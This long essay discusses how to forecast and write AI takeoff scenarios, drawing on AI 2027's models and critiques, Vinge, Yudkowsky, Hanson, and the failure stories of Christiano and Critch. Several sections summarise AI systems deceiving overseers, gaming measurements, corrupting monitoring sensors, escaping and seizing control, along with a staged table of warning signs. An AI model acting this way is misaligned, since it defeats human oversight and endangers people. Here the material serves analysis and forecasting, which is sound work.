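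The team revised the model again in 2026. Until then, a software improvement had taken effect as soon as the company discovered it. In the revised version, the company first has to train an AI with the improvement, which makes takeoffs somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, which tends to speed takeoffs up.

The team also revised its approach to the start of the takeoff. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In Kokotajlo's simple version, uplift is 2 today, the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and coding is fully automated when uplift reaches 20, which takes about 21 months. A reader who thinks today's uplift is only 1.5 can easily redo the calculation and get 26 months.

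### titotal's critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism of the *AI 2027* models was about the starting date. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and text of the timelines model, which the team had used to forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder.

One version of that model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters gave roughly 40 percent of their weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the doubling times form the same kind of series as in the r = 2 case above and add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. A reader cited by titotal changed the starting horizon in the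 code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

titotal found little justification for a curve with this property. The model also applied a speed-up from AI research to all its curves, so even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than that. When titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools had added between 3 and 30 percent.

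Another objection to anyone who extrapolates from so little data is that very different curves can fit it. METR's series had 11 points at the time, and titotal fitted two curves to them almost equally well. The time horizon in 2030 is infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that the original model had important limitations and a few outright errors. After the team fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon version with Lifland's settings. The response disputes that the model was bad, arguing that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model does better. A note on AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* records that the team had replaced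 the model by the end of the year.

The reply is right that a published model has an advantage over a hunch, since titotal could find the errors only because the team had released its code. But the correction was 27 months, three times as long as the takeoff in the story, so the month-by-month chapter headings are much more precise than the model could support. The critique didn't address the takeoff forecast, so someone who accepts every point could move the superhuman coder to late 2029 and still have superintelligence arrive nine months later.

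### Choosing a clock

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The story would change with the speed. In five years, the United States holds at least one presidential election, Congress has time to pass laws, and companies can build chip factories. In ten weeks, the president can do little except give orders to people who already work for him.

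If a takeoff lasts seconds or hours, no human character can find out about it and respond before it ends, so the writer has to tell it from the machine's side or begin the story afterwards. A takeoff this fast also requires the strong technical assumption that the AI can find improvements without training runs or large experiments, which take days or months.

In a takeoff that lasts months, people have time to hold meetings, leak documents and vote, but the AI they are discussing has usually changed by the time they act. AI 2027 describes a company called OpenBrain whose AI in September 2027, Agent-4, runs as many copies that each think roughly fifty times as fast as a person. During a one-hour meeting about whether to trust Agent-4, each copy has the equivalent of about two days to think.

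A gap measured in calendar time can also mislead readers about a race. In August 2027 the Chinese company in the story is two months behind OpenBrain, which at the published multipliers equals 20 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In October it is still two months behind, but the gap now equals 75 months of ordinary progress. If a character mentions only the calendar gap, the race will look steady even though the leader is pulling away.

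Chapters of equal length have a similar effect. The early 2026 chapter covers about four months, in which OpenBrain makes six months' worth of algorithmic progress. The September 2027 chapter covers one month, in which it makes fifty months' worth. At that pace, a chapter containing only six months' worth of progress would cover three or four days.

A takeoff that lasts years leaves time for treaties and inspections, as in *AI 2040*. If the public in such a story still doesn't notice the takeoff, the writer needs some explanation other than speed.

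### Two checks on the pace

A writer should test the pace of the takeoff before drafting, because changing it later can take a lot of work. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that moving the scenario's takeoff to a different year, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have taken a great deal of work. The team finished its takeoff forecast fairly late. The forecast affected the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise it mostly explained the reasoning behind a story that already existed.

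The first way to check a takeoff's speed is to add up the progress. Between August and November 2027, OpenBrain goes from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would take humans alone 19 years. OpenBrain makes 25 months of progress in August and 50 in September, a little over six years in total. That leaves almost thirteen years of progress for October, so the multiplier must average about 150 that month. This is consistent with the supplement, in which it reaches 250 by November. But the October chapter is mostly about a newspaper leak, subpoenas and a new oversight committee, so readers could miss that more progress happens that month than in the previous nine combined.

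If the calculation had given two years instead of nineteen, the writer would have had to move the later date, raise the multiplier or argue that the gap is smaller. The result need not be exact, since the 80 percent interval for this gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Almost any story fits within an interval that wide, so the check is better at finding contradictions within a story than at finding unrealistic stories.

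The other check is whether the slowest step the story needs fits between its dates. A novel in which a company trains a new model from scratch every two weeks fails this check if each training run takes three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid this problem by having OpenBrain switch, in June 2027, from starting giant training runs to updating its existing model almost continuously. The check also applies to steps that people carry out. In May, the government gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to obtain a security clearance. That deadline would be ordinary in 2025, but at the multipliers for May and June, OpenBrain makes more than a year's algorithmic progress before the deadline passes.

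## Describing a mind that the author cannot follow

A writer can use a growth model to work out the month in which an AI becomes far cleverer than the people who built it. But the writer, who is probably no cleverer than those people, then has to decide what the AI does next.

### Vinge's wall

The novelist Vernor Vinge met this problem early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee that scientists have made more intelligent with a computer. The natural sequel would have been about the first person to get the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reprints Vinge's account.

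Campbell's objection applied to any author, however talented. An author can imagine an improved chimpanzee because it ends up about as clever as the author. But to know what a much cleverer mind would think of, the author would have to think of it too.

Vinge came to believe that all of science fiction had this problem. In a 1983 column for *Omni* magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he wrote that the prospect of greater intelligences already "haunts" writers because it makes realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said that writers who try to work out the consequences of technology had run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

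In notes from 2003, printed in the 2013 edition of *Technological Singularity*, Vinge mentions a "bag of tricks" that writers can use to deny that superhuman machines are possible or to keep them away from the plot. He used one in his Zones novels, where the level of technology that a civilisation can reach depends on where in the galaxy it is. In the Slow Zone, progress levels off after a few centuries and people remember the present as an "era of failed dreams". A forecaster could read the Slow Zone as a scenario in which no takeoff happens, but could not learn from it what a takeoff would be like.

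### Predicting the result without the moves

Arbital, an online reference work that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to write, gives a partial answer to Campbell, which it calls Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes smarter than the people watching it, they become less able to predict what it will do, but more confident about what it will achieve.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better than its programmers could, so they could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. But they still knew that it would try to win, and the better it played, the surer they could be that it would beat them.

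Chess ratings put numbers on this confidence. In the Elo system, a player with a rating d points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With an advantage of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. With 800 points it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. The only input is the difference between the ratings, so somebody who had never learned how the pieces move could use the formula to forecast a result.

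Predicting the moves is far harder. If a spectator has an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, the chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

The formula also shows how much the confidence depends on the size of the gap. *Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. That is 0.58 points per game, or an advantage of only about 60 rating points. A spectator who knew that figure in advance would have been only slightly more confident about the result of any one game than about a coin toss. So a writer who says that the AI was bound to win is claiming that it is much cleverer than its opponents, and the growth model behind the story has to allow enough time for a gap that large to develop.

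Arbital adds a thought experiment about surprise. Suppose a person gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Before each move, the person's predictions for the two programs are identical. But when Deep Blue makes a move the person thought unlikely, the person should expect to do worse, because Deep Blue has probably found a strong move. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

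Writers can use this to test the baffling behaviour they often give to superintelligent characters. If an AI buys a disused salt mine for no evident reason, it could be acting with a purpose, like Deep Blue, or at random, like RandomBlue, and readers can tell only from what happens later. If the mine never helps the AI, the author has described a machine that acts at random.

### Where the comparison with chess fails

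Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had chosen it. In a takeoff story, the characters may have no idea what the AI's goal is, so knowing that it will probably achieve that goal doesn't help them much.

An author can still make some guesses about a mind they cannot follow. In an example from Arbital, somebody finds a well-made alien machine and recognises superconducting cables in it. The finder could tell that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, a forecaster can expect an ambitious AI to seek more energy and computing power without knowing its goal, because these would help with almost any ambitious goal. Alignment researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Whether the AI would leave people alive once it had enough is much harder to say, because that depends on the goal.

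Chess also has fixed rules that both players know. In the real world, nobody has a complete list of possible moves, which probably favours the cleverer side because it can find moves its opponents didn't know existed. But Arbital notes that a superhuman player has no advantage in a game so simple that people already know the best play. For example, no machine can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses.

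Chess players begin with equal forces, and the Elo formula has no term for unequal ones. Skill can make up for some missing pieces, but a player with only a king cannot checkmate. At the start of a conflict with a new AI, however, people would control nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations.

A chess player who loses can also play another game, while an AI caught altering its successor's training data might not get another chance. Suppose an AI must win ten such contests in a row, and treat the expected scores above as its chances of winning each one. At 0.91 per contest, its chance of winning all ten is 0.39, and at 0.99 it is 0.90. A plot with a long series of deceptions therefore needs a much wider gap in ability than a plot with one.

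Above all, Elo ratings summarise games that people have played. Nobody has played against a superintelligence for control of the world, so nobody knows what d would be. The chess calculation supports the claim that an AI will probably get what it wants if it is far more able than its opponents at whatever the conflict requires and starts with enough resources to act. A writer still has to argue that both conditions hold.

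### Outcomes, lower bounds and limits

The easiest way to write about such an AI is to report what it achieves and leave out how. An author can write "By June it had copies running in forty countries" without superhuman thinking, because the sentence claims only a result, which Vingean uncertainty permits. But it gives a forecaster no mechanism to examine, and readers can't tell whether the author left the plan out because people couldn't have understood it or because no plan would have worked. Including intermediate results helps. If the AI has earned ten million dollars by March and rented computers under false names by April, readers can at least judge whether forty countries by June is a plausible next step.

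Writers who want to show the plan can limit the AI to strategies that a human could devise, and present the result as a lower bound on the AI's chances. If a novelist can find a plan that would work, a superintelligence could find it too, and would choose another only if the other looked better. If experts give the novelist's plan a 30 percent chance of success, an AI that could think of it and judge its options correctly would have at least a 30 percent chance of succeeding by some route. The chance that the AI would use this particular plan is much smaller, because it would probably prefer one that the novelist never thought of.

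The bound holds only if the plan would work. A novelist can write that an AI designs a lethal virus, but unless a biologist confirms that such a virus could exist, the sentence is no evidence of what any mind could do. Readers can also draw the wrong lesson from a plan that would work. If the AI in a novel escapes through an employee's laptop and a real company responds by banning laptops, the company has closed one route, but a cleverer opponent would probably have used another. Forecasters make the same mistake when they watch for the laptop as an early sign.

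A writer who cannot follow an AI's thoughts can still use physics to work out some of what it cannot do. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. After 12 bounces, an atom-sized uncertainty about the ball's starting position grows as large as the disks, so nobody can predict its path any further, however clever they are. A story in which an AI foresees the twentieth bounce is wrong. But an AI that controlled the flippers could still win at pinball by correcting the ball's path as it went.

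Limits on resources usually matter sooner than limits from physics. At the start of a chapter, an author can list the chips, money and machinery that the AI controls, and rule out anything that would need more. The author needs to revise this list as the story goes on, because an AI that is good at persuading people or breaking into computers can take over other people's resources. The AI also has to wait for experiments that depend on slow processes, such as bacteria growing in a dish.

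### Making humans the fast thinkers

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) casts humanity, rather than an AI, as the superintelligence. It is set in a world much like this one, except that the average IQ is 140. One night the stars start to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern that scientists read as a string of bits. The flickering stops after a month and a half and about four million bits, and does not resume for ten years. Scientists eventually work out that each burst is a frame of something like a film, shot in a universe with different physics.

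Thousands of years and many frames later, people can see creatures with tentacles trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that the aliens are powerful but not very bright, and that the human universe is probably a simulation running on an alien computer. They decide to pretend to be stupid as well. Over millions of years they study alien psychology, persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, and work out the aliens' equivalent of protein chemistry. They then pay an alien to mix some vials that arrive by post, and the mixture assembles itself into tiny machines under human control. This takes the humans half a billion years, but only three days have passed for the aliens since they began talking to their creations, and they never suspect anything.

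Readers can follow every step because the thinkers are human. They can also see why the aliens noticed nothing, which would be harder to convey if the thinker were a machine. Yudkowsky treats the story as a lower bound, since his humans come nowhere near the theoretical limit on what a mind could learn from the flickering. One bit can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 33 bits are enough to single out one person among the eight billion on Earth, and the first frame alone contains four million bits. Yudkowsky complains that people who hear that something has a limit tend to assume the limit is modest, though even the power of an exploding star has a limit.

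He also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. The qualification matters because Einstein's and Newton's predictions for an apple near the ground differ by roughly one part in a billion, while a webcam might measure the apple's position to one part in a thousand. A clever enough mind could think of both theories, but it could not tell from three frames which was right.

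A forecaster should not borrow the story's timing either. The humans get half a billion years in three days, so they think about sixty billion times as fast as the aliens. At the fiftyfold speed of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, three days would give each copy only about five months to think. A group of clever people can get a lot done in five months, but nobody would expect them to decode the physics of another universe.

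Speed may not be the most important difference. Vinge's 1993 essay distinguishes "weak superhumanity" (a human mind running faster) from "strong superhumanity" (a better kind of mind). He doubts that a sped-up dog mind would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of "doggy living". The humans in *That Alien Message* are only somewhat cleverer than real ones, so the story is almost entirely about the weak form. They also have human motives, and hide their abilities because they fear what the aliens might do. A reader who expects an AI to hide its abilities too has to assume that it would have a similar fear or some other reason to hide.

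### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, organised a discussion of Vinge's ideas in 1998. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for people who would otherwise think seriously about the future. In his view, human-level minds can understand higher ones at least in general terms. Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against this view. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that such minds are unknowable, but he was ready to defend a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in that wording.

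Hanson later tried to show how much ordinary social science could predict. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of ems, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, and covers subjects as different as cooling systems, retirement, religion and love. Its central argument, as the economist Bryan Caplan outlines it on Econlib, is that once employers can copy a worker like software, competition drives wages down to nearly the cost of the computer that runs the copy. For example, suppose that running an em costs $1 an hour and its work is worth $20. As long as ems earn much more than $1, somebody can profit by making another copy and charging slightly less, so Hanson can predict low wages without knowing what any em is thinking.

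In *Finale*, the closing chapter, Hanson answers the objection that nobody can predict the behaviour of creatures cleverer than themselves. If that were true, he argues, social scientists would be worse at predicting clever people than other people, and he doesn't believe they are. This is a good argument about people. An economist can expect physicists to drive less when petrol costs more without understanding any physics. The argument is weaker for a superintelligence, which would differ from both economists and physicists far more than they differ from each other.

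Vinge had pointed out this weakness long before the book appeared. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) wrote that speeding up a simulated brain gives only weak superhumanity, because the people inside "would not become much greater within themselves". Ems have human motives and friendships, so the social sciences apply to them almost by construction. An AI not copied from a human brain might have no interest in status or love, in which case much of the book would not apply to it. In a later comment on one of Hanson's articles, which Hanson quotes on his blog, Vinge praised the economic insights but added that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part.

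Even for ems, economics leaves a lot undecided, and two economists who start from the same premise can predict very different societies. In his 2016 Econlib review, Caplan accepts the technology for the sake of argument but still finds that Hanson's reasoning "isn't very rigorous". In another Econlib post, he argues that everything depends on whose brains people choose to copy, which no standard theory settles. He expects them to pick the most robot-like people and treat the copies as slaves, in which case at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

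Although they disagree, Hanson and Yudkowsky both forecast a result without forecasting the moves that lead to it. Yudkowsky's kind of forecast depends on knowing one agent's goal and how far ahead it is, while Hanson's wage argument depends on competition among many agents, any of which would lose work if it charged too much. If one company owned the only AI that could do the $20 work, it could keep charging nearly $20 even if the computers cost very little to run.

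A writer who wants to rely on economics should first check how many of the AIs compete with one another. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in *AI 2027* all work for OpenBrain and do not bid against one another, so the wage argument, which assumes competition, does not apply to them.

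## Telling it through people on the outside

A writer can avoid inventing superhuman thoughts by telling the story through people who have no access to them. Customers, scientists, voters and travellers who return too late know roughly what a forecaster without inside information would know, so the writer can portray their ignorance honestly. The writer still has to decide what these people notice, and whether they notice it while they can still act.

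### Arriving after it is over

In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, people travel into the future using "bobbles", spheres inside which time stops. Those who were inside one at a certain point in the twenty-third century come out to an Earth without people. As Walton (2009) recounts in *Murder in deep time*, some of them band together and jump forward in stages, waiting for the last bobbles to open so that there will be enough people for a community. Before one jump, somebody arranges for Marta Korolev, one of the leaders, to be left outside the bobble. She dies alone, and a policeman named Wil Brierson has to find out who stranded her.

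The book therefore contains two mysteries, and Brierson solves the murder but not the disappearance. Marta kept a diary, which Walton calls the key to the murder case, but the people who vanished left no similar record.

The survivors' best evidence about the vanishing is the equipment they brought with them. Each of them left at a known date with the technology of that date, so the equipment is a rough record of how fast technology advanced until the last of them left. A reader who commented on Walton's review, and warned that the details might be wrong, remembered a couple who spent their life savings on the best equipment available before they entered a bobble. In the reader's account, another couple left a few months later with ordinary supplies from a local shop, and those supplies were far better.

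Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) also begins long after its takeoff, as SF Encyclopedia notes, but its characters know what caused it. In the late twenty-first century, an AI called the Eschaton emerged so quickly that people were at first unaware of it, according to the magazine Strange Horizons. It then scattered most of them across distant planets without asking, and left a message forbidding anyone to use time travel to interfere with its past. The sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), begins with the destruction of an inhabited planet's star, and its characters search for the human culprits.

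Stross's characters can work out at least one of the Eschaton's goals. It forbids people to meddle with its past, so it presumably wants to stop anyone from preventing its creation. This inference helps people who live under the ban, but it would not have helped a forecaster on Earth before the takeoff, who had nothing to observe.

*Singularity Sky* has a second upheaval, which people do get to watch. The Festival, a civilisation of minds uploaded into computers, visits a backward colony called Rochard's World. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (72)*, describes how the Festival accepts information and entertainment in exchange for machines that can make almost anything, which soon ends scarcity, while the colony's rulers prepare to fight. The colonists can see everything the Festival hands out but barely understand what the Festival is.

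### Living beside it

Ted Chiang's very short story "The Evolution of Human Science" is about people left behind as others advanced. It first appeared in *Nature* as "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000) and takes the form of an editorial in a future science journal. The superior minds are "metahumans" rather than AI, people who received a gene therapy as embryos. They exchange findings directly between brains, and the journal prints translations that even the most brilliant humans find puzzling. The journal last received a report of original research 25 years ago.

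In the editorial, human scientists now study metahuman science instead of nature. Some interpret the translated papers, and experiments have recently confirmed one group's reading of ten-year-old work on genetics. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work. The most speculative researchers measure metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a particle collider under the Gobi Desert that gives off a puzzling pattern of neutrinos. They use a portable neutrino detector that is also a metahuman device, and they don't know how it works.

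The metahumans openly publish terabytes of material, but the humans still can't follow it. The experimental confirmation matters most for a forecaster, because it means people can check a claim they couldn't have discovered. Chiang's editor also reassures readers that humans are in no danger, since there is no evidence that metahumans compete with them, but this reassurance depends on the editor being able to recognise such evidence.

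In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the outsider is a customer. Theodore, a lonely letter-writer, installs an operating system that calls itself Samantha, and they fall in love. He learns about her progress only from what she tells him. She mentions that a group of operating systems has built a new version of the dead philosopher Alan Watts, and asks Theodore's permission to talk to Watts without words. Later, he can't reach her for a few frightening minutes. When she returns, she says the systems have written an upgrade that lets them run on something other than matter. Theodore then asks for the first time how many other people she is talking to, and she tells him 8,316.

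Soon afterwards all the systems leave. Samantha explains that being with him is like reading a book whose words have drifted almost infinitely far apart. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that minds inside a computer might see the outside world slow down. Theodore learns what the takeoff was like for her, but not where she is going or how the upgrade works. The film realistically shows how little a user would know, but it also shows that he could have learned a bit more by asking months earlier. The company that sold Samantha could have counted her conversations at any time.

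### When a whole society stops understanding

Several safety analyses use the same viewpoint on a larger scale. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe without a villain or a clear beginning. AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, and the measurements gradually stop reflecting what people want. For example, an automated police force could reduce reported crime by preventing crime, or by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

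Christiano describes what different groups would notice. Much of the public vaguely senses that something has gone wrong and supports reforms, but aims them badly. Intellectuals disagree about whether things are going wrong, because people are getting richer and the AI systems' influence looks a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some governments slow down and fall behind. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that society has lost control.

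In the second half of the essay, some systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while it helps them gain influence. An automated company might occasionally run off with its customers' money. Such failures could serve as warnings, but Christiano points out that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one. People could then lose control for good during a war or natural disaster, as one automated system after another fails. It could also happen quietly, with a general giving an order that nobody carries out.

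A forecaster can turn the first half of this account into a test. If recorded crime fell steeply while hospitals treated as many stab wounds as before, the official figure would look suspicious. This test works only as long as the hospitals collect their own numbers and the police system can't alter them.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story driven by competition. Software that automates management spreads because companies without it fall behind. Automated companies begin trading mostly with each other, in digital currencies that leave no paper trail for regulators. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them, and lawyers can't show any harm because goods are so cheap. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival,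 people depend on the companies and can't stop them, and the drinking water and oxygen run out.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up and governments demand more reports, until countries with looser rules pull ahead. Critch thinks competition would lead to the same outcome whatever order jobs disappear in, so forecasters shouldn't rely on that order.

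The ending of Critch's story depends on the companies' AIs having the wrong goals as well as on competition. A fully automated company whose AI served its owners could trade just as quickly as the others, and its owners would want to keep the oxygen. Critch gives the AIs the wrong goals by having training produce their true objectives, which are opaque.

Critch also tells a fast version, in which a company releases software on Day 1 for automated organisations that negotiate deals. Five are running by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60, and by Day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice. By the end of the first year everyone can see the results, which include 100,000 free houses a day. Nearly everyone is delighted, and some religious leaders call it a miracle.

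In the second year factories start building factories, each producing five more a day. If a factory covers one square kilometre and nothing slows the process, one factory would multiply into enough to cover all the land on Earth in eleven days. Anyone who became suspicious only when this began would have almost no time to act. Day 1 has no date, so nobody can say when the story should have started. But if a company released such software, forecasters could check after a month whether five of these organisations existed.

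### What people could have noticed in time

People can use what they notice to prevent an outcome only while they can still change course. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a society that has handed its work to 100 billion AI employees, and said that "eventually, you're not going to be able to roll back those changes". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying to reverse the changes.

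In *Marooned in Realtime*, there was little to observe before the vanishing:

- From the nineteenth century on, almost every measure of progress grew exponentially, and predictions that had sounded absurd came true.
- By about 2200, people could increase human intelligence.
- Equipment improved so quickly that travellers who left at slightly different times had very different technology.
- Early in the twenty-third century, a group of slightly enhanced people found ways to extract antimatter from the sun and build a time machine.
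- Two years later, a more enhanced group found such projects boring.

The details about antimatter and boredom come from a blog essay, *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012). Exponential growth had continued for centuries without anyone vanishing, so it couldn't be used to predict when people would vanish. The boredom is more interesting because it shows a change in what people wanted as well as in what they could do, but an outsider would have had to ask the right people within a very short time to learn of it.

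*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), also by Christiano, offers far more to observe. He imagines a fairly competent society whose AI systems all learn to make things look good to people. The table follows the story until the systems take over the cameras and other sensors meant to detect trouble.

| Stage | What people could observe | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | AI runs factories, shipping, construction and investment, and designs weapons and new AI. Solar farms, power plants and chip factories go up very fast. Investors fear missing out, and generals fear falling behind China. | Understand and redirect most of it |
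| Judging by results | Nobody can explain why one factory design or war plan beats another. People check profits, products and war games instead. | Change what they reward |
| Early frauds | An AI adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme. A factory and its auditors invent a good quarter. Drones in a war game let a city fall and fake its messages. | Penalise each fraud, and add auditors and cameras |
| Factories for factories | New industrial centres in empty regions make mostly parts for other factories. Academics study machines they could not have designed. Chief executives repeat what AI tells them to say, AI lobbyists shape regulations, and commanders no longer understand their armies. | Shut everything down, if China does too |
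| Drone crime | Drones can steal and kidnap, and nobody can trace them. Cities install automated defences, and new rules and surveillance solve the problem in ways nobody understands. | Approve or reject what AI proposes |
| Comfort | People are healthier and happier by every measure they have. Treaties appear to work because nobody is dying. | Very little, since AI now also designs the monitoring |
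| Useless alarms | Watchdog AIs, whose warnings once led to real changes, can now frighten people about anything. Some auditors never find a problem, and others always report one that they can't demonstrate. Inspectors take a factory apart and can't tell what the parts are for. | Nothing they can rely on |

After that, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors so quickly that no report mentions it. The systems replace their own training data with good news and kill or stop anyone who interferes.

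Most of the early entries would also appear in a boom that ended well. The frauds are better evidence, but they become rarer as people correct them, and a society whose AI had become honest would see the same decline. Christiano suspects that a real society would be less competent than the one in his story, and that AI would openly steal from people much earlier. Such a society would suffer more at first and have clearer warnings.

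The most useful early sign may be a rise in factories that mainly supply other factories. National statisticians already track how much industries sell to each other and how much reaches consumers, and in the story this shift happens while people can still shut everything down. An ordinary investment boom would also change these figures for a while. Another possible sign is how much human attention each AI system gets. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI if there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each deployment. Companies could publish how many hours of human work each system receives.

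Vinge's novel offers rival theories about the vanishing and says roughly which century it happened in, but it gives no mechanism that a forecaster could work through. Christiano's story does describe a mechanism, though without numbers. It also includes a decision that might determine the ending, since a joint shutdown with China remains possible for some time. The story has no dates, but he centres it on a world that goes from "kind of weird" to the singularity in about three years, and guesses that the real interval would be between three and thirty. He also describes several variants.

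The closest Christiano comes to giving a probability is to place the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on three scales: how hard alignment turns out to be, how well society copes, and how bad the outcome is. These affect one another, so multiplying the percentiles wouldn't give the probability of the whole story. He had already conceded in the 2019 essay that any precise vision of catastrophe is "highly unlikely".

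### What an empty planet can rule out

Forecasters also complain that when a story leaves the takeoff out, the unexplained gap fits any theory. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, one character blames aliens, another blames war, and none of them can prove the others wrong. The *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a 2013 study of science fiction, goes through their theories and suggests that Vinge chose between them largely by temperament. He found an alien invasion too pessimistic and thought people too resourceful for a nuclear war to finish them off. That leaves the singularity, but eliminating the other theories is weak evidence for it unless the list was complete. The singularity theory also rules out almost nothing, because it holds that people came to have goals that nobody else could understand.

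But the aftermath rules out some theories. Fifty million years after the vanishing, Earth has new species of plants and animals, which could not have evolved if automated factories had used up the oxygen and water, as in Critch's stories. An AI that stayed and turned the whole planet to its own purposes doesn't fit either. One of Vinge's travellers, Della Lu, explores the galaxy and finds two other civilisations that vanished in a similar way. This makes a purely local accident less likely, though perhaps every advanced civilisation eventually fights the same kind of war. In *Her*, the systems leave the cities and computers intact, so they evidently didn't need to take them from people.

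This evidence reaches the survivors too late to help them, but a writer can work backwards from it to decide what people would have seen beforehand under each theory. An AI that was going to use up the planet would first have to build many factories, which outsiders could count. If people instead outgrew human concerns and left, as Vinge seems to favour, the only warning might have been a few abandoned projects, such as the antimatter works at the sun. That warning would be easy to miss, because people abandon projects in every century.

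## Telling it through people inside the developer

Most published scenarios follow the staff of the company that builds the AI. Researchers there see test results months before anyone else, executives decide what to release, and officials come in for briefings. A writer who stays close to these people can report what happened, when, and who decided it. This becomes harder partway through the takeoff, when the staff stop understanding their own company's research. The writer must then either limit the story to what the staff understand or tell it from another point of view.

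### OpenBrain month by month

*AI 2027* is the fullest example. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented a company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and they put its rivals three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research. In mid-2026 China's leader starts gathering his country's best researchers into one effort around a company called DeepCent. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it keeps from the public, and in February Chinese spies steal it. Agent-3 takes over the coding in March, and a cheaper version goes on sale in July. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, and some staff suspect it is working against them. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company, and the committee has to decide whether OpenBrain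 may keep using Agent-4.

Five chapters cover the period from mid-2025 to the end of 2026, and from January 2027 each chapter covers a single month. The team warns that its forecast also gets weaker at that point, because until then it had mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.

AI 2027 supplements its story with data and detailed predictions. On the website, a panel beside the text updates its figures as the reader scrolls, and the printed version has a small chart in the margin at the start of each chapter. The chapter for late 2026 adds a summary of the year, in which OpenBrain earns $35 billion and needs 6 gigawatts of power at its peak, and AI uses 2.5 percent of America's generating capacity. Readers can open boxes that explain technical ideas, and many of the most exact predictions are in the footnotes. For example, in the main text, the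 AI agents of mid-2025 struggle to find users. A footnote adds the prediction that they will score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled person scores about 70. A forecaster who is short of time would do better to start with the panel and the footnotes.

### How the staff lose their grasp

In early 2026 the staff are still in charge. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-1 to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", and people get good work from it by giving it small pieces of a job. By January 2027 every researcher at OpenBrain manages a team of AIs, and far fewer people know what the company has. According to a footnote, those who know are 200 OpenBrain staff (only ten of whom work on alignment), 50 government officials and the Chinese spies. If the company employs about 3,000 people, as an earlier chapter implies, more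 than nine in ten of them don't know.

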